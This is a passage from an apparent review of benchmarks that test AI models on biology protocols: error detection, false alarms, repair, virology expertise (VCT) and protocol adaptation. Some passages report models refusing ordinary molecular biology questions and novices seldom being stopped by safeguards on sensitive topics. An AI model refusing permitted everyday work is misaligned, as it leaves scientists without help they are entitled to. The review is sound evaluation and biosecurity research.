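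Only BioLP-bench requires a model to judge whether a change is harmless. A model that tends to object to the first unusual detail could do well on ProtocolQA, where the writer planted one error and no harmless changes, but do badly on BioLP-bench.

Declining to answer could also lower a model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 27% of the ProtocolQA questions unanswered, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. If they had skipped BioLP-bench protocols at the same rates, Claude would have been right on about 10% of those it attempted and GPT-4o on about 18%. The gap between them would shrink from ten points to eight, so skipping explains little of it.

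Finally, BioLP-bench uses a model to grade answers. A lenient grader may give credit to an answer that lists several possible mistakes instead of choosing one. Developers who use different graders or grading instructions can also get different scores for the same answers.

A tester could separate these causes by using the same faulty protocols in different formats, first giving the model the failed result and the answer options, then removing them one at a time. Until someone does this, a good ProtocolQA score is weak evidence that a model can check a protocol before use.

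### BioProBench and machine-made errors

Writing hundreds of faulty protocols by hand is slow. BioProBench contains more than 550,000 questions based on 27,000 human-written protocols. Writing those questions at five minutes each would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work, so Liu and colleagues had to automate the job.

The basic way to test error correction is to change a detail, such as a reagent or a temperature, in a passage from a real protocol and use the original as the reference answer. Unaltered passages can make up about half of the test, so that a model has to recognise both correct and incorrect ones.

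The best model spotted errors with 65% accuracy, which fits Liu and colleagues' conclusion that models can handle general scientific text but often fail to reason precisely from one step to the next. Fluency with scientific prose is not enough to check a protocol, because a protocol can read smoothly and still be wrong.

Automation makes large tests practical, but it also introduces errors. An automatic change may turn out to be harmless, so a model that correctly accepts the passage is marked wrong. The original passage may already contain a mistake, so a model that spots it is also marked wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect checker would score 95%. Adding more questions of the same quality reduces the random variation in scores but doesn't correct this error.

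Other teams' experience suggests these problems are common. Li and colleagues generated about 4,000 candidate errors for their LabCompiler benchmark and kept 2,400 after automatic screening and quality control. Shao and colleagues, who trained the protocol checker BioPRM, removed 591 items with unresolved review questions and 37 duplicates.

Machine-made errors can also look artificial. One example from Shao and colleagues involves assembling a genome from long DNA reads. A program should compare the reads with a draft of the genome, but the altered version has it compare the draft with itself. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake, and a model could notice the repetition without knowing anything about genomes.

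### False alarms on correct protocols

Shao and colleagues measured false alarms directly, with a test set of 1,345 correct protocols and 1,304 with at least one error. Each model judged every protocol as a whole and each of its steps. The first two columns of the table show how often the models flagged faulty and correct protocols. The last column gives an estimate of how many alarms would be false in a laboratory where one protocol in ten is faulty.

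| Model | Faulty protocols flagged | Correct protocols flagged | False alarms if 1 in 10 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-6-luna | 75% | 43% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73% | 35% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% | 63% |
| BioPRM | 80% | 9% | 51% |

If 10 of 100 protocols were faulty, GPT-6-luna would flag an estimated 7 or 8 of them, along with about 38 of the 90 correct ones. About five in six warnings would be false alarms, and after a few weeks many people would probably stop reading them.

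When GPT-6-luna finds no error in a protocol, the chance that the protocol is faulty falls from 10% to about 5%, which is useful but far from guaranteeing that the protocol is correct.

The general-purpose models differ mainly in how readily they flag a protocol as faulty. Qwen3.8-flash-next flags few correct protocols but misses half of the faulty ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 catches more of the faulty ones but also flags many correct ones. A model can catch nearly every error by flagging nearly every protocol. One medical checker that Shao and colleagues adapted to the task flagged 99.9% of the faulty protocols and 99.8% of the correct ones.

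Accuracy on single steps can hide this problem. About 89% of the steps in the test were correct, so a program that approved every step would score 89%. GPT-6-luna scored 88% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86%, both slightly lower, although they found more than half of the faulty steps.

#### A checker trained for the job

BioPRM did best on both counts. Shao and colleagues built it by training Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on about 22,000 labelled protocols. Before this training, the model flagged only 9% of the faulty protocols. Some of the training protocols came in pairs that differed in a single detail of one step, and BioPRM learned to give the faulty version of that step a higher error score. Because both versions share the same general topic and style, this discourages a checker from reacting to those features.

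The comparison favours BioPRM because it was trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test. The protocols were also short, with at most seven steps. In a 90-step protocol, a checker has many more chances to raise a false alarm, and a mistake may depend on something mentioned dozens of steps earlier. Even in these short protocols, BioPRM found and correctly labelled only 49% of the steps that relied on something an earlier step had not provided or that was no longer available.

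Some of the false alarms may be justified. Shao and colleagues treat the original protocols as correct but do not claim that each would work in a laboratory, and nobody ran them. If a model flagged a real flaw in an original, it would have been counted as a false alarm. But the originals would need to be remarkably bad for real flaws to explain why Claude Sonnet 5 flagged half of them.

### Naming an error and repairing it

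The LabCompiler benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, is the most detailed test of repair. It has 2,000 test protocols with planted errors, 500 for each of the four error types. Five reviewers with doctorates checked a fifth of these. The other 259 protocols contain the natural errors from student teams.

The model has to name the type of error and produce a corrected protocol. The repair score has three levels:

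- 2 points if the repair fully resolves the error and agrees scientifically with the reference
- 1 point if the repair is partly right but has a minor omission or inaccuracy
- 0 points if the error remains or the repair introduces a serious new one

If the instruction to add polymerase were deleted from the yeast PCR protocol, a repair that restored 0.5 µl of Taq polymerase would earn 2 points. "Add polymerase", without an amount, would probably earn 1. A repair that suggested more cycles would earn 0, because PCR cannot copy DNA without the enzyme. Repairs do not have to match the wording of the reference.

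Li and colleagues averaged the marks of the two model graders, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and converted them to a scale of 0 to 100. Biologists scored a sample without seeing the graders' marks, and their scores were within two points of the graders' on average. This supports the overall scores better than the mark for any one repair, because averages can agree even when individual marks differ.

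| Type of error | Claude Opus 5: type named | Claude Opus 5: repair score | GPT-5.6 Sol: type named | GPT-5.6 Sol: repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 78.4% | 38.9 | 79.6% | 39.0 |
| Ambiguity | 47.4% | 25.3 | 48.2% | 26.8 |
| Wrong parameter or reagent | 79.4% | 61.2 | 72.6% | 52.6 |
| Inconsistency between steps | 54.4% | 56.2 | 48.4% | 55.3 |

Half-right repairs earn half credit, so a repair score of 38.9 means that Claude Opus 5 fully repaired at most 38.9% of the protocols. So in at least 39 of every 100 protocols with a missing step, the model named the right type of error but did not fully repair it.

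A random guess among the four error types is right 25% of the time, while a blind repair almost never works, so naming is the easier task in that respect. A model can also do well on one type by naming it too often. MiniMax-M3 correctly named 68% of the missing steps but only 27% of the ambiguities, barely above chance, so it may default to "missing step".

#### Where the right answer can be found

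The differences between the rows depend largely on how much of the answer the protocol still contains. If a protocol says to mix reagents for 10 tubes and then fill 16, a model can repair the inconsistency by comparing the two sentences. It can do this without naming the error correctly, which is why repair scores in the last row are slightly higher than naming scores.

When a protocol is missing a step, the later steps may show that something is missing but not what it is. The model has to supply the reagent, the amount, the time and the right place in the sequence from its own knowledge, and it can get any of these wrong.

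Ambiguities are the hardest to repair because the missing value may be impossible to work out. If "500 µl of buffer" has become "an appropriate amount of buffer", several volumes might work. Asking whoever wrote the protocol may be sensible, but it leaves the error in place and might earn no points, so part of the low score in that row reflects how answers are scored.

An experiment with LabCompiler fits this explanation. The system repairs a protocol, checks the result against a list of requirements and tries again if the repair fails, up to 12 times. Compared with a single attempt, the repeated checks raised the repair score by 10.4 points for inconsistencies and 9.1 for wrong parameters or reagents. The gain was only 1.7 points for missing steps, where the text is less likely to contain the answer.

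#### Stored troubleshooting experience

To build LabCompiler's memory, Li and colleagues had the system try to repair practice protocols, compare its repairs with the correct versions, and record general lessons about finding and fixing errors. The underlying model did not change. The researchers froze the memory before the test and drew the practice and test errors from different protocols, so the system could not look up a stored answer.

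More practice produced better results:

| Practice protocols | Type named correctly | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.9% | 46.9 |
| 200 | 72.5% | 50.1 |
| 400 | 77.6% | 54.0 |

The second 200 protocols helped about as much as the first 200, so the benefit had not levelled off. But the lessons helped LabCompiler name mistakes more than repair them. With the full memory, it named 93.8% of the missing steps, up from 80.0%, while its repair score for them rose only from 39.1 to 44.4. A lesson such as "check that something stops the reaction before the wash" helps with spotting a missing step but doesn't supply the right chemical for every reaction.

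Natural errors showed the same imbalance. On the student protocols, the memory added 22 points to naming but only 10 to repair, and LabCompiler still left at least 44% of the protocols without a complete repair. The experts received $10 for each student protocol they kept, which may have encouraged them to include some doubtful cases, but they had to provide a defensible correction for each one.

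The LabCompiler benchmark takes off points for serious new mistakes made during a repair, but it cannot measure how often a model would damage a correct protocol, because every protocol in it contains an error. Given the false alarms that Shao and colleagues found, unnecessary repairs could be a problem for anyone who lets a model edit protocols automatically.

### Using a checker that finds more than it can fix

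Models are less reliable at repairing a mistake than at naming it, and this matters more to a beginner than to an experienced biologist. If a model detects that nothing stops the labelling reaction before the cells are washed, someone who knows the technique can supply the missing step and ignore the model's version. A beginner needs the model to supply the step too. A correct diagnosis may even make things worse by leading the beginner to trust a repair with the wrong reagent or amount.

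How much checking a proposed repair needs depends on the type of error. For an inconsistency, the user can compare the two conflicting steps, which takes a minute and little expertise. A new reagent or an added step needs support from outside the protocol, such as the manufacturer's instructions or a colleague who has done the experiment. If the original was vague, the value the model suggests is one of several possibilities. LabCompiler is designed to leave such questions to a person when it lacks the evidence to settle them.

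False alarms also do less harm when the user is an expert. In the yeast PCR, an experienced user can immediately dismiss a warning about 32 cycles, while a beginner might change the number back or lower it further, introducing a new problem. Asking the model to list possible errors without rewriting the protocol reduces this risk, because the original stays intact and the user decides on each proposed change separately.

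## The Virology Capabilities Test and the comparison with expert virologists

Most tests of protocol troubleshooting use a working protocol with a mistake added. For the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), virologists instead wrote questions based on problems in their own laboratories. The developers also tested virologists on questions from their own specialties and compared each of them with the models. In April 2025, the developers reported that the virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

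### Writing and filtering the questions

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and scientists at MIT and a Brazilian university. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the contributors had at least one year of graduate-level research experience and just under six years on average. SecureBio wanted questions that mattered for laboratory work, that a web search could not easily answer, and whose answers other experts agreed with. It worked in three stages:

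1. Sixty-eight experts submitted more than 500 questions based on their own experiments.
2. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions. Writers and reviewers did not know each other's names.
3. People without the expertise tried to answer the questions using web search. If they succeeded, SecureBio dropped the question.

More than a third of the questions were dropped, leaving 322. Of these, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. Images make the test more realistic because virologists judge many results by eye. A PCR question, for example, could show a photograph of a gel instead of the words "no band", so the model would have to notice the missing band itself.

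The test focuses on methods that are useful in medicine but could also help someone cause harm. SecureBio left out general molecular biology, as well as a small part of virology that it considered too hazardous.

Sources disagree on how many experts worked on the test's questions. SecureBio's figure of 68 covers everyone who submitted questions. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, counts 57 virologists who helped develop the 322-question test, which probably leaves out people whose questions did not pass review. Neither figure is the number of virologists who took the test.

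A later experiment suggests that the web-search filter worked. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave VCT questions to people with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. The participants had up to 90 minutes per question and could use the internet but not AI. They scored 5.1%, close to what blind guessing would give.

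### Choosing every true statement

VCT uses multiple-response questions, each with four to ten statements about an experiment. A question in this style about the yeast PCR might show a gel with a smear where there used to be a clean band. It would explain that someone had lowered the annealing temperature from 61 °C to 58 °C and raised the number of cycles from 30 to 35, with magnesium at 4.0 mM. The statements might be:

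- A. Going back to 61 °C is a sensible change.
- B. Adding more magnesium is likely to sharpen the band.
- C. Running fewer cycles is worth trying.
- D. The smear shows that the polymerase had stopped working.
- E. Testing a lower magnesium concentration is worthwhile.

The answer is A, C and E. Someone who chooses only A and C has found two good remedies but gets no credit, just like someone who chooses B and D. Random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time with five statements and 0.1% with ten.

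### Ranking a model against each virologist

Virology is a broad field, and a specialist in one family of viruses may never have used the methods needed for another. A single exam for everyone would have tested breadth more than expertise. SecureBio therefore made the comparison one virologist at a time:

1. Each virologist named the areas they knew best.
2. SecureBio gave them questions from those areas, leaving out any that they had helped to write or review.
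3. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.
4. SecureBio compared the virologist's score with the model's score on the same questions.
5. The share of virologists whom the model outscored became its percentile.

If a virologist answers 5 of 20 questions correctly and the model answers 9 of the same 20, the model has outscored that virologist. A model at the 94th percentile outscored 94% of the virologists it was compared with. Virologists answered different sets of questions, so some may have had harder questions than others, but the model was always compared with each virologist on the same questions.

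The 94% figure is a fairer measure of whether o3 outperformed the virologists than the two headline scores. The virologists' 22.1% is their average on their matched sets, while o3's 43.8% covers the whole test.

### The results of April 2025

Several older models also outscored most of the virologists. GPT-4o outscored 53% of them, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67%, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81% and o1 89%. SecureBio puts o3 at the 94th percentile, and AI Frontiers puts it at the 95th.

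Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, so a model that could outscore the median virologist existed more than a year before anyone published the comparison. It was not one of the reasoning models that appeared later that year, and SecureBio concluded that models did not first surpass the median virologist because of long reasoning.

o3 still answered 56.2% of the questions wrongly, or about 181 out of 322, while the virologists got 77.9% of theirs wrong. Its error rate was about 28% lower than the experts', but it was far from reliable. Later models have done better, and by April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had scored 52.0% and beaten every virologist who had taken the test.

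### Why experts scored only 22%

The virologists' average looks surprisingly low for people answering questions in their own field, but all-or-nothing scoring explains much of this. If every judgement is independent and equally likely to be right, the published scores give a rough estimate of how well the virologists and o3 judged single statements.

| Statements per question | Virologists, per statement | o3, per statement |
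|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 81% |
| 7 | 81% | 89% |
| 10 | 86% | 92% |

If each question had seven statements, the virologists would have misjudged about one statement in five and o3 about one in nine. An error rate of one in five is a much more believable measure of an expert's ability than the score of 22.1%. These are only estimates, because real questions vary in length and difficulty.

How large the model's advantage looks also depends on the scoring rule and on whether the comparison is absolute or relative. In the seven-statement case, scoring per statement instead of per question shrinks the gap from 22 percentage points to 8. But o3's error rate is about 43% lower than the virologists' per statement, compared with 28% lower per question.

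Zhang and colleagues measured partial credit by counting how many statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer. Novices who could use AI models still did better on this measure than novices who could not, so strict scoring did not create that difference. Applying the same measure to the virologists and the models would show whether strict scoring distorts their ranking.

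#### An answer key based on agreement

The answer counted as correct for each question is the one a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio had expected individual experts to match this consensus more often than they did. It suspects that models do well because their training data contains the views of many experts, and so they reproduce something like the wisdom of a crowd.

This helps someone who wants standard advice, but it helps less when that advice is wrong, as it was for magnesium in the yeast PCR. A scientist who knows better could then get the question wrong according to the answer key.

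SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and someone would have to run the experiment to find out which was right. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written on leaving the post of director of SecureBio's AI group in 2026, Donoughe argues that this problem will grow, because experts cannot write a reliable answer key for models that know more than they do. One alternative is to ask models to predict the results of new experiments, then check the predictions against the results. That would not work for judging a new theory or research direction, whose value may take years to become clear.

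### What an expert baseline can bear

The 94% figure compares o3 with a virologist who works alone for up to half an hour. That is a reasonable comparison for a student deciding whether to ask a chatbot or an expert a quick question, but a poor measure of what virologists can do when an experiment matters to them.

#### Time, motivation and colleagues

In a real laboratory, a virologist with a failed experiment may have days to think about it. They can look through old notes, repeat a step, run a control (a parallel reaction with a known result) or ask colleagues. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls constantly asking for help as a student, taking pictures of cells or gels to people who had worked with a technique for two to twenty years. The test conditions ruled out this usual way of solving such problems.

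Human experts' motivation also affects the comparison, as FutureHouse found with LAB-Bench. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state, at a minimum, how long people had and what resources they could use. It also recommends strong incentives for participants, and warns that a badly run comparison can underestimate human performance and make a model look more dangerous than it is.

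*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, used a much more demanding design. Researchers recruited 24 experts and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted every task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

Counting the best expert attempt at each question would have raised the human baseline on VCT considerably. If two virologists each had a 22.1% chance of answering any question correctly, at least one would succeed on about 39% of questions, or fewer if both tended to fail on the same ones. o3's lead would still look much smaller. However, this standard is generous to the experts, because two virologists who disagree in the lab have no answer key to check.

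#### Average, percentile or consensus

As with the open-ended ProtocolQA, the choice of human score can decide whether a model counts as outperforming the experts. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), which discusses the same problem in language tests, recommends that test developers explain whether they averaged individual scores or took a majority vote, and that they publish each person's answers so that others can recalculate the result.

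Whether models outperform experts on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test can depend on which expert score is used for comparison. OpenAI wrote the multiple-choice questions with Gryphon Scientific and has never published them. Some cover facts that an outsider could learn only by tracking down a paper's author or knowing someone in the field, and others cover problems whose solutions are familiar only to people who have tried the protocol. In August 2025, every model in the gpt-oss comparison scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%, but none exceeded the experts' consensus score of 80%.

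The experts' most common answers score higher than most individual experts because those who know the answer all choose it, while mistakes tend to scatter across different options. Counting votes doesn't require an answer key, so a laboratory could use this method in practice.

VCT has no published consensus score for its test-takers, but the estimates for single statements suggest how a small panel might do. If three virologists voted on each of seven statements, and each was right 81% of the time, the majority would get all seven right on a little under half of the questions, which is slightly better than o3. The estimate ranges from about a third with four statements to nearly 60% with ten, and shared misconceptions would lower it. A panel of three might well have matched o3, which outscored 94% of the virologists individually.

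#### A different human average for virology

OpenAI also uses a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. The human average on this set is 40%, compared with 22.1% on VCT. All the models OpenAI compared in August 2025 scored above 40%, and o3 scored highest.

OpenAI's higher average may reflect differences between the tests rather than better virologists. The number of questions is different, and OpenAI describes its version as multiple choice, which may be easier than selecting every true statement. If each question had five options and one correct answer, for example, random guessing would score 20% on average. Correcting for guessing would then reduce 40% to 25%, which is close to the VCT average.

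A model that scores 35% would therefore be well above the human average on one set of SecureBio virology questions and below it on the other. Readers can learn little from a statement that a model "exceeds the expert baseline in virology" without knowing the question set, the format and the kind of baseline.

### SecureBio's later tests

SecureBio later developed tests for other parts of biology, most in the same format. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers techniques that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory, such as cutting DNA with enzymes and detecting proteins. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because of their potential for misuse. World Class Biology is instead meant to test whether a model can replace a scientist with very rare knowledge.

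The table gives the versions that Reflection AI used for its open-weight model Beam, as described in the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Test | Questions | Format | Human reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200, text only | Multiple response | 33% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100, text only | Multiple response | 31% |
| World Class Biology | 96, text only | Free text, marked with a rubric | 14% |
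| VCT, second version | 279, of which 107 are text only | Multiple response | 21.1% on the text-only questions |

These human scores also represent different things. For the molecular biology and pathogen tests, the reference score is above the median expert's on questions matched to their field. For World Class Biology, it is above the average for biologists with PhDs. For the new version of VCT, it is an expert score on the part of the test without images, so it cannot replace the original 22.1% on the full test.

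World Class Biology groups its questions into research scenarios. Its rubric lists points that a good answer must contain and scientific errors that it must avoid. Listing the errors discourages answers that mention every idea that might be relevant.

Refusals make some of the scores hard to interpret. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 declined more than 90% of the questions about human pathogens, a result that reflects its safeguards more than its knowledge. It also declined more than half of the questions about molecular biology. Those questions cover everyday techniques, so the same caution would have inconvenienced many biologists.

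Developers can also run the same test in different ways. To make scores easier to compare, SecureBio now tests every model with the same settings and publishes the results on a dashboard.

### What the developers concluded about safeguards

VCT covers standard methods that scientists use every day for beneficial work, and SecureBio does not claim that the test measures how dangerous a model is. SecureBio argues that a model able to troubleshoot these methods can probably help with more dangerous ones too. It therefore treats expert-level help as having both good and harmful uses, even when the particular question is harmless.

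The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* recommends that public models withhold expert guidance on the methods most likely to help someone cause mass harm, while researchers at legitimate institutions keep access. It proposes "know-your-customer" checks, in which a company verifies who a user is and where they work before removing the restrictions. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told TIME that it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months (Chow, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*).

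Legitimate researchers have much to gain from keeping access to AI models. After the test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that could match them would make them more productive. Almost all expected a large benefit, although none used language models in their work at the time.

#### How companies responded

The test's developers had sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication. According to Chow, xAI published a framework in which it said it might train its models to decline harmful virology requests and add filters to their inputs and outputs. OpenAI said it had added protections to o3 and o4-mini that had caught 98.7% of unsafe biological conversations during a thousand hours of testing. Anthropic included VCT results in its system cards but did not announce specific measures in response, and Google declined to comment.

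Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected to leaving safeguards to companies, because careful ones spend time and money on them while others can skip them. He wanted governments to require testing before a model's release.

In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the novices with access to AI models gave no sign of having trouble getting past the safeguards. Some of the tasks involved ordinary biology that a model had no reason to refuse, so this figure doesn't directly measure how often safeguards fail on dangerous requests. But it suggests that safeguards were seldom a serious obstacle for people working on sensitive topics.

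#### The argument about numbers

Hendrycks and Hiscott make the strongest claim about the risk, arguing that the probability of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude if AI models give everyone who can use them the skills of virologists from top programmes. They estimate that there are a few hundred such virologists, and that hundreds of millions of people can use the models.

The calculation holds only if being able to ask a model for expert answers gives a person an expert's skills, which it may not. The number of people able to carry out the work may grow far less than the number who can ask about it. Disagreement over what VCT results mean for risk is mainly about how much less.

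### Can written questions measure practical skill?

Ho and Berg, who criticized ProtocolQA in their review for Epoch AI, consider VCT much more informative because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. But they doubt that multiple-choice scores can show how much a model would help an amateur. In their view, a low score would be good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous.

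One reason is that some knowledge is physical. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of keeping a cell culture free of contamination. A fungal spore from household dust can take over the dish. People learn through practice how to hold a pipette, when to change gloves and what a spoiled culture smells like. Someone may still contaminate the next dish after a model has correctly described all of this to them.

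Ho and Berg think sceptics may exaggerate the importance of manual skill and tacit knowledge. Virologists do not usually name manual skill as the main obstacle, and much of what people call tacit knowledge can be put into words. They think sceptics may also exaggerate the obstacle posed by equipment, because although virology requires expensive laboratories, quite a few people already work in one.

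Donoughe also says that, in SecureBio's experience, scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with each other and how hard it is to write down what they know. If so, written tests capture more of an expert's skill than experts think. This is an informed opinion from someone who helped develop the tests, and Donoughe acknowledges that how much expertise can't be written down is still an open empirical question.

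#### Knowing what to ask

The test's questions may also be better than those a layperson would ask. An expert wrote each one, chose the relevant details and described them in the right terms. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* points out that a layperson may not know what to ask, even if the model would give a good answer.

SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can guide a beginner until they get stuck, and that VCT then tests the problems the virologists judged people most likely to fail at without an experienced guide. This answer is fair for a patient beginner who recognises that something has gone wrong, but weaker for one who doesn't notice the problem or who leaves out the detail that would have explained it.

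The results from Zhang and colleagues show that AI models can help novices a lot when someone else has written the question. Their novices scored 27.7% on VCT with AI models and 5.1% without them, while the experts scored 22.2%. The comparison with the experts is uneven because the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had at most 30.

On the molecular biology test, novices with AI models scored 25.3%, below both the experts' 32.5% and the 49.2% that the best model scored on its own. About half of all participants with AI access expressed uncertainty when the models disagreed, which may help explain why the novices failed to pick out the best advice. A model's score can therefore be higher than what a beginner achieves with it, even on a written test.

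VCT may also understate what a model can offer because the model gets only one turn, as Cai notes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work. In a real conversation, the model could ask for the missing detail, suggest a control and revise its advice after seeing the result. That would most help someone whose initial description was poor.

These effects work in opposite directions, and a question-and-answer test cannot show which is larger. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) call the link between SecureBio's test scores and real-world risk an open question. Laboratory trials can address it more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one such trial with novices and warns that strong scores on tests like VCT may overestimate how much a model helps with laboratory work.

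## Errors in protocols that models write or adapt

A model that writes a protocol has many more chances to make a mistake than one that looks for a single planted error. If a protocol involves 30 decisions and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole protocol will be right about 55% of the time. With 90 decisions, that falls to about 16%.

Biologists often adapt published protocols, which can cause a different kind of error because details that were correct in the original may be wrong for the new experiment. Suppose someone wants to use the yeast PCR protocol to copy a gene twice as long as GAL3. Besides the obvious change of ordering new primers, they need to give the enzyme more time to copy the longer stretch, expect the band at a different place on the gel, and probably change the annealing temperature to suit the new primers.

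Protocols that models write are harder to grade than answers about a planted error, because two protocols that differ in most of their details can both work. Running thousands of them in a wet lab would take too long, so testers have compared the text with a human-written version, scored it with a rubric, or simulated the experiment on a computer.

### Comparing the text with a human version

BioProBench, the large collection of machine-made questions, includes a test of writing protocols. The model receives key information from a real protocol and has to organise it into a complete set of steps, so it does not have to invent an experiment. Liu and colleagues scored the results on two main measures:

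- Step recall is the share of steps in the human version that also appear in the model's version.
- Step precision is the share of steps in the model's version that also appear in the human one.

If the human version has five steps and the model writes eight, and four of them match, recall is 80% and precision is 50%. A program converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then counts two steps as a match if their lists are similar enough.

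The ten models, which date from 2023 to 2025, did badly. Even the model with the best recall, 42.8%, left out more than half of the steps. Precision was between 20% and 32%. Asking the models to reason before writing made most of them worse.

Liu and colleagues then let a model look up relevant passages in their library of 27,000 protocols, which raised recall to 62.2%. The test came from the same collection, so this may overstate how much a library would help with an unfamiliar experiment. On 108 protocol questions from LAB-Bench, the library raised accuracy only from 60% to 64%.

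These measures are better at detecting missing steps than wrong ones. A step with 0.8 µl of magnesium chloride instead of 8 µl would probably still count as a match, because the two sentences differ by a single number. A valid alternative to a human step might not match anything. So the low scores show that the models' protocols were quite different from the human ones, but they don't measure how many would have failed.

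### BenchBench-Protocol

Benchling, which makes software for planning and recording laboratory work, released BenchBench-Protocol in August 2026. It has 149 tasks about adapting protocols. Benchling's team compared 96 published protocols with the versions that scientists had edited for their own experiments, and used the differences to write questions and rubrics. At least two reviewers, each with a PhD and three or more years of experience, rated every task, and the team kept only the tasks with high ratings.

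Only 14 of the tasks are mainly about writing or changing a procedure. Most of the others involve checking a plan (38 tasks), interpreting a result (35), troubleshooting (29) or saying what to record (23). The overall score therefore measures judgement about adapted protocols more than the ability to write them.

#### How the rubric works

Each point in the rubric has a weight, *w*, that reflects its importance. A model grader gives the answer a mark, *m*, for each point: 2 for full credit, 1 for partial credit and 0 for none. The score is the weighted total divided by the highest possible total:

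score = sum of (w × m) / (2 × sum of w)

For the longer yeast gene, a rubric and one model's marks might look like this:

| What the answer should do | Weight | Mark | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the copying step to about 2 minutes | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Choose an annealing temperature for the new primers | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Give the new size of the expected band | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
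| Include a control reaction with the original primers | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | | 13 | 20 |

The model scores 13/20, or 65%. It gets partial credit for the annealing temperature because it identified the need for a change but gave no value. If the user keeps the old temperature, the gel could be empty despite what the model got right, so the score is not the probability that the experiment will work.

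#### Scores and repeated attempts

Sivakumar reports results for nine models, all run with internet access and at their highest reasoning settings. Each model attempted every task ten times. The table gives each model's average score and its score when only the best of its ten answers to each task is counted.

| Model | Average attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% |
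| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% |

The best of Claude Opus 5's ten answers earned only about three quarters of the credit. Repeated attempts help when a model makes a mistake only some of the time, but not when it overlooks the same consequence every time. Choosing the best answer also does not combine the correct parts of several. If one attempt gets the temperature right and another the band size, neither earns full marks.

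In practice, a scientist would probably gain less than the gain in the table, because picking the best answer requires the rubric, and a scientist who needs to ask the model would not already know everything in the rubric.

Some scores are low partly because attempts without a usable answer counted as zero. GLM 5.2 gave badly formatted answers in 12.1% of its attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1% of the requests. Kimi K3 lost 4.2% of its attempts to formatting. It would have averaged about 47.7%, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, if only its valid answers had been counted.

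The models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. They did worse at troubleshooting and adapting procedures. Sivakumar tentatively attributes this to the tacit knowledge these tasks require and to questions that ask what an expert would consider the most likely cause or the best approach.

#### No human score, and a grader among the contestants

Nobody has measured how well scientists do on BenchBench-Protocol. Reviewers judged the questions answerable, but an expert might still score below 100%, or even below 59.2%. Each rubric starts from what one scientist did, and another competent scientist might have made a different change. Benchling also chose difficult tasks, so models may do better on the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work.

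GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models, graded all the answers. To check for bias, Benchling had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 tasks. The two graders gave the same mark 81.2% of the time, and Claude scored every model higher, by 5.7 percentage points on average. It raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score by 4.8 points, so there is no sign that Terra's grading was biased towards its own answers. Claude raised its own score by 10.6 points, more than any other model's, which could reflect a bias towards answers like its own.

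Claude Opus 5 came first with either grader, so the choice of grader doesn't explain its lead. But differences of a few points between models or between graders mean little.

### The protocol tests in Anthropic's system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes two tests on molecular biology protocols. In "troubleshooting", models detect and fix errors. In "understanding", which Benchling created, they take a protocol from the internet and extend it in new directions. The models could search the web, run code and edit files.

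| Model | Troubleshooting | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.1% | 78.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66.7% | 68.1% |
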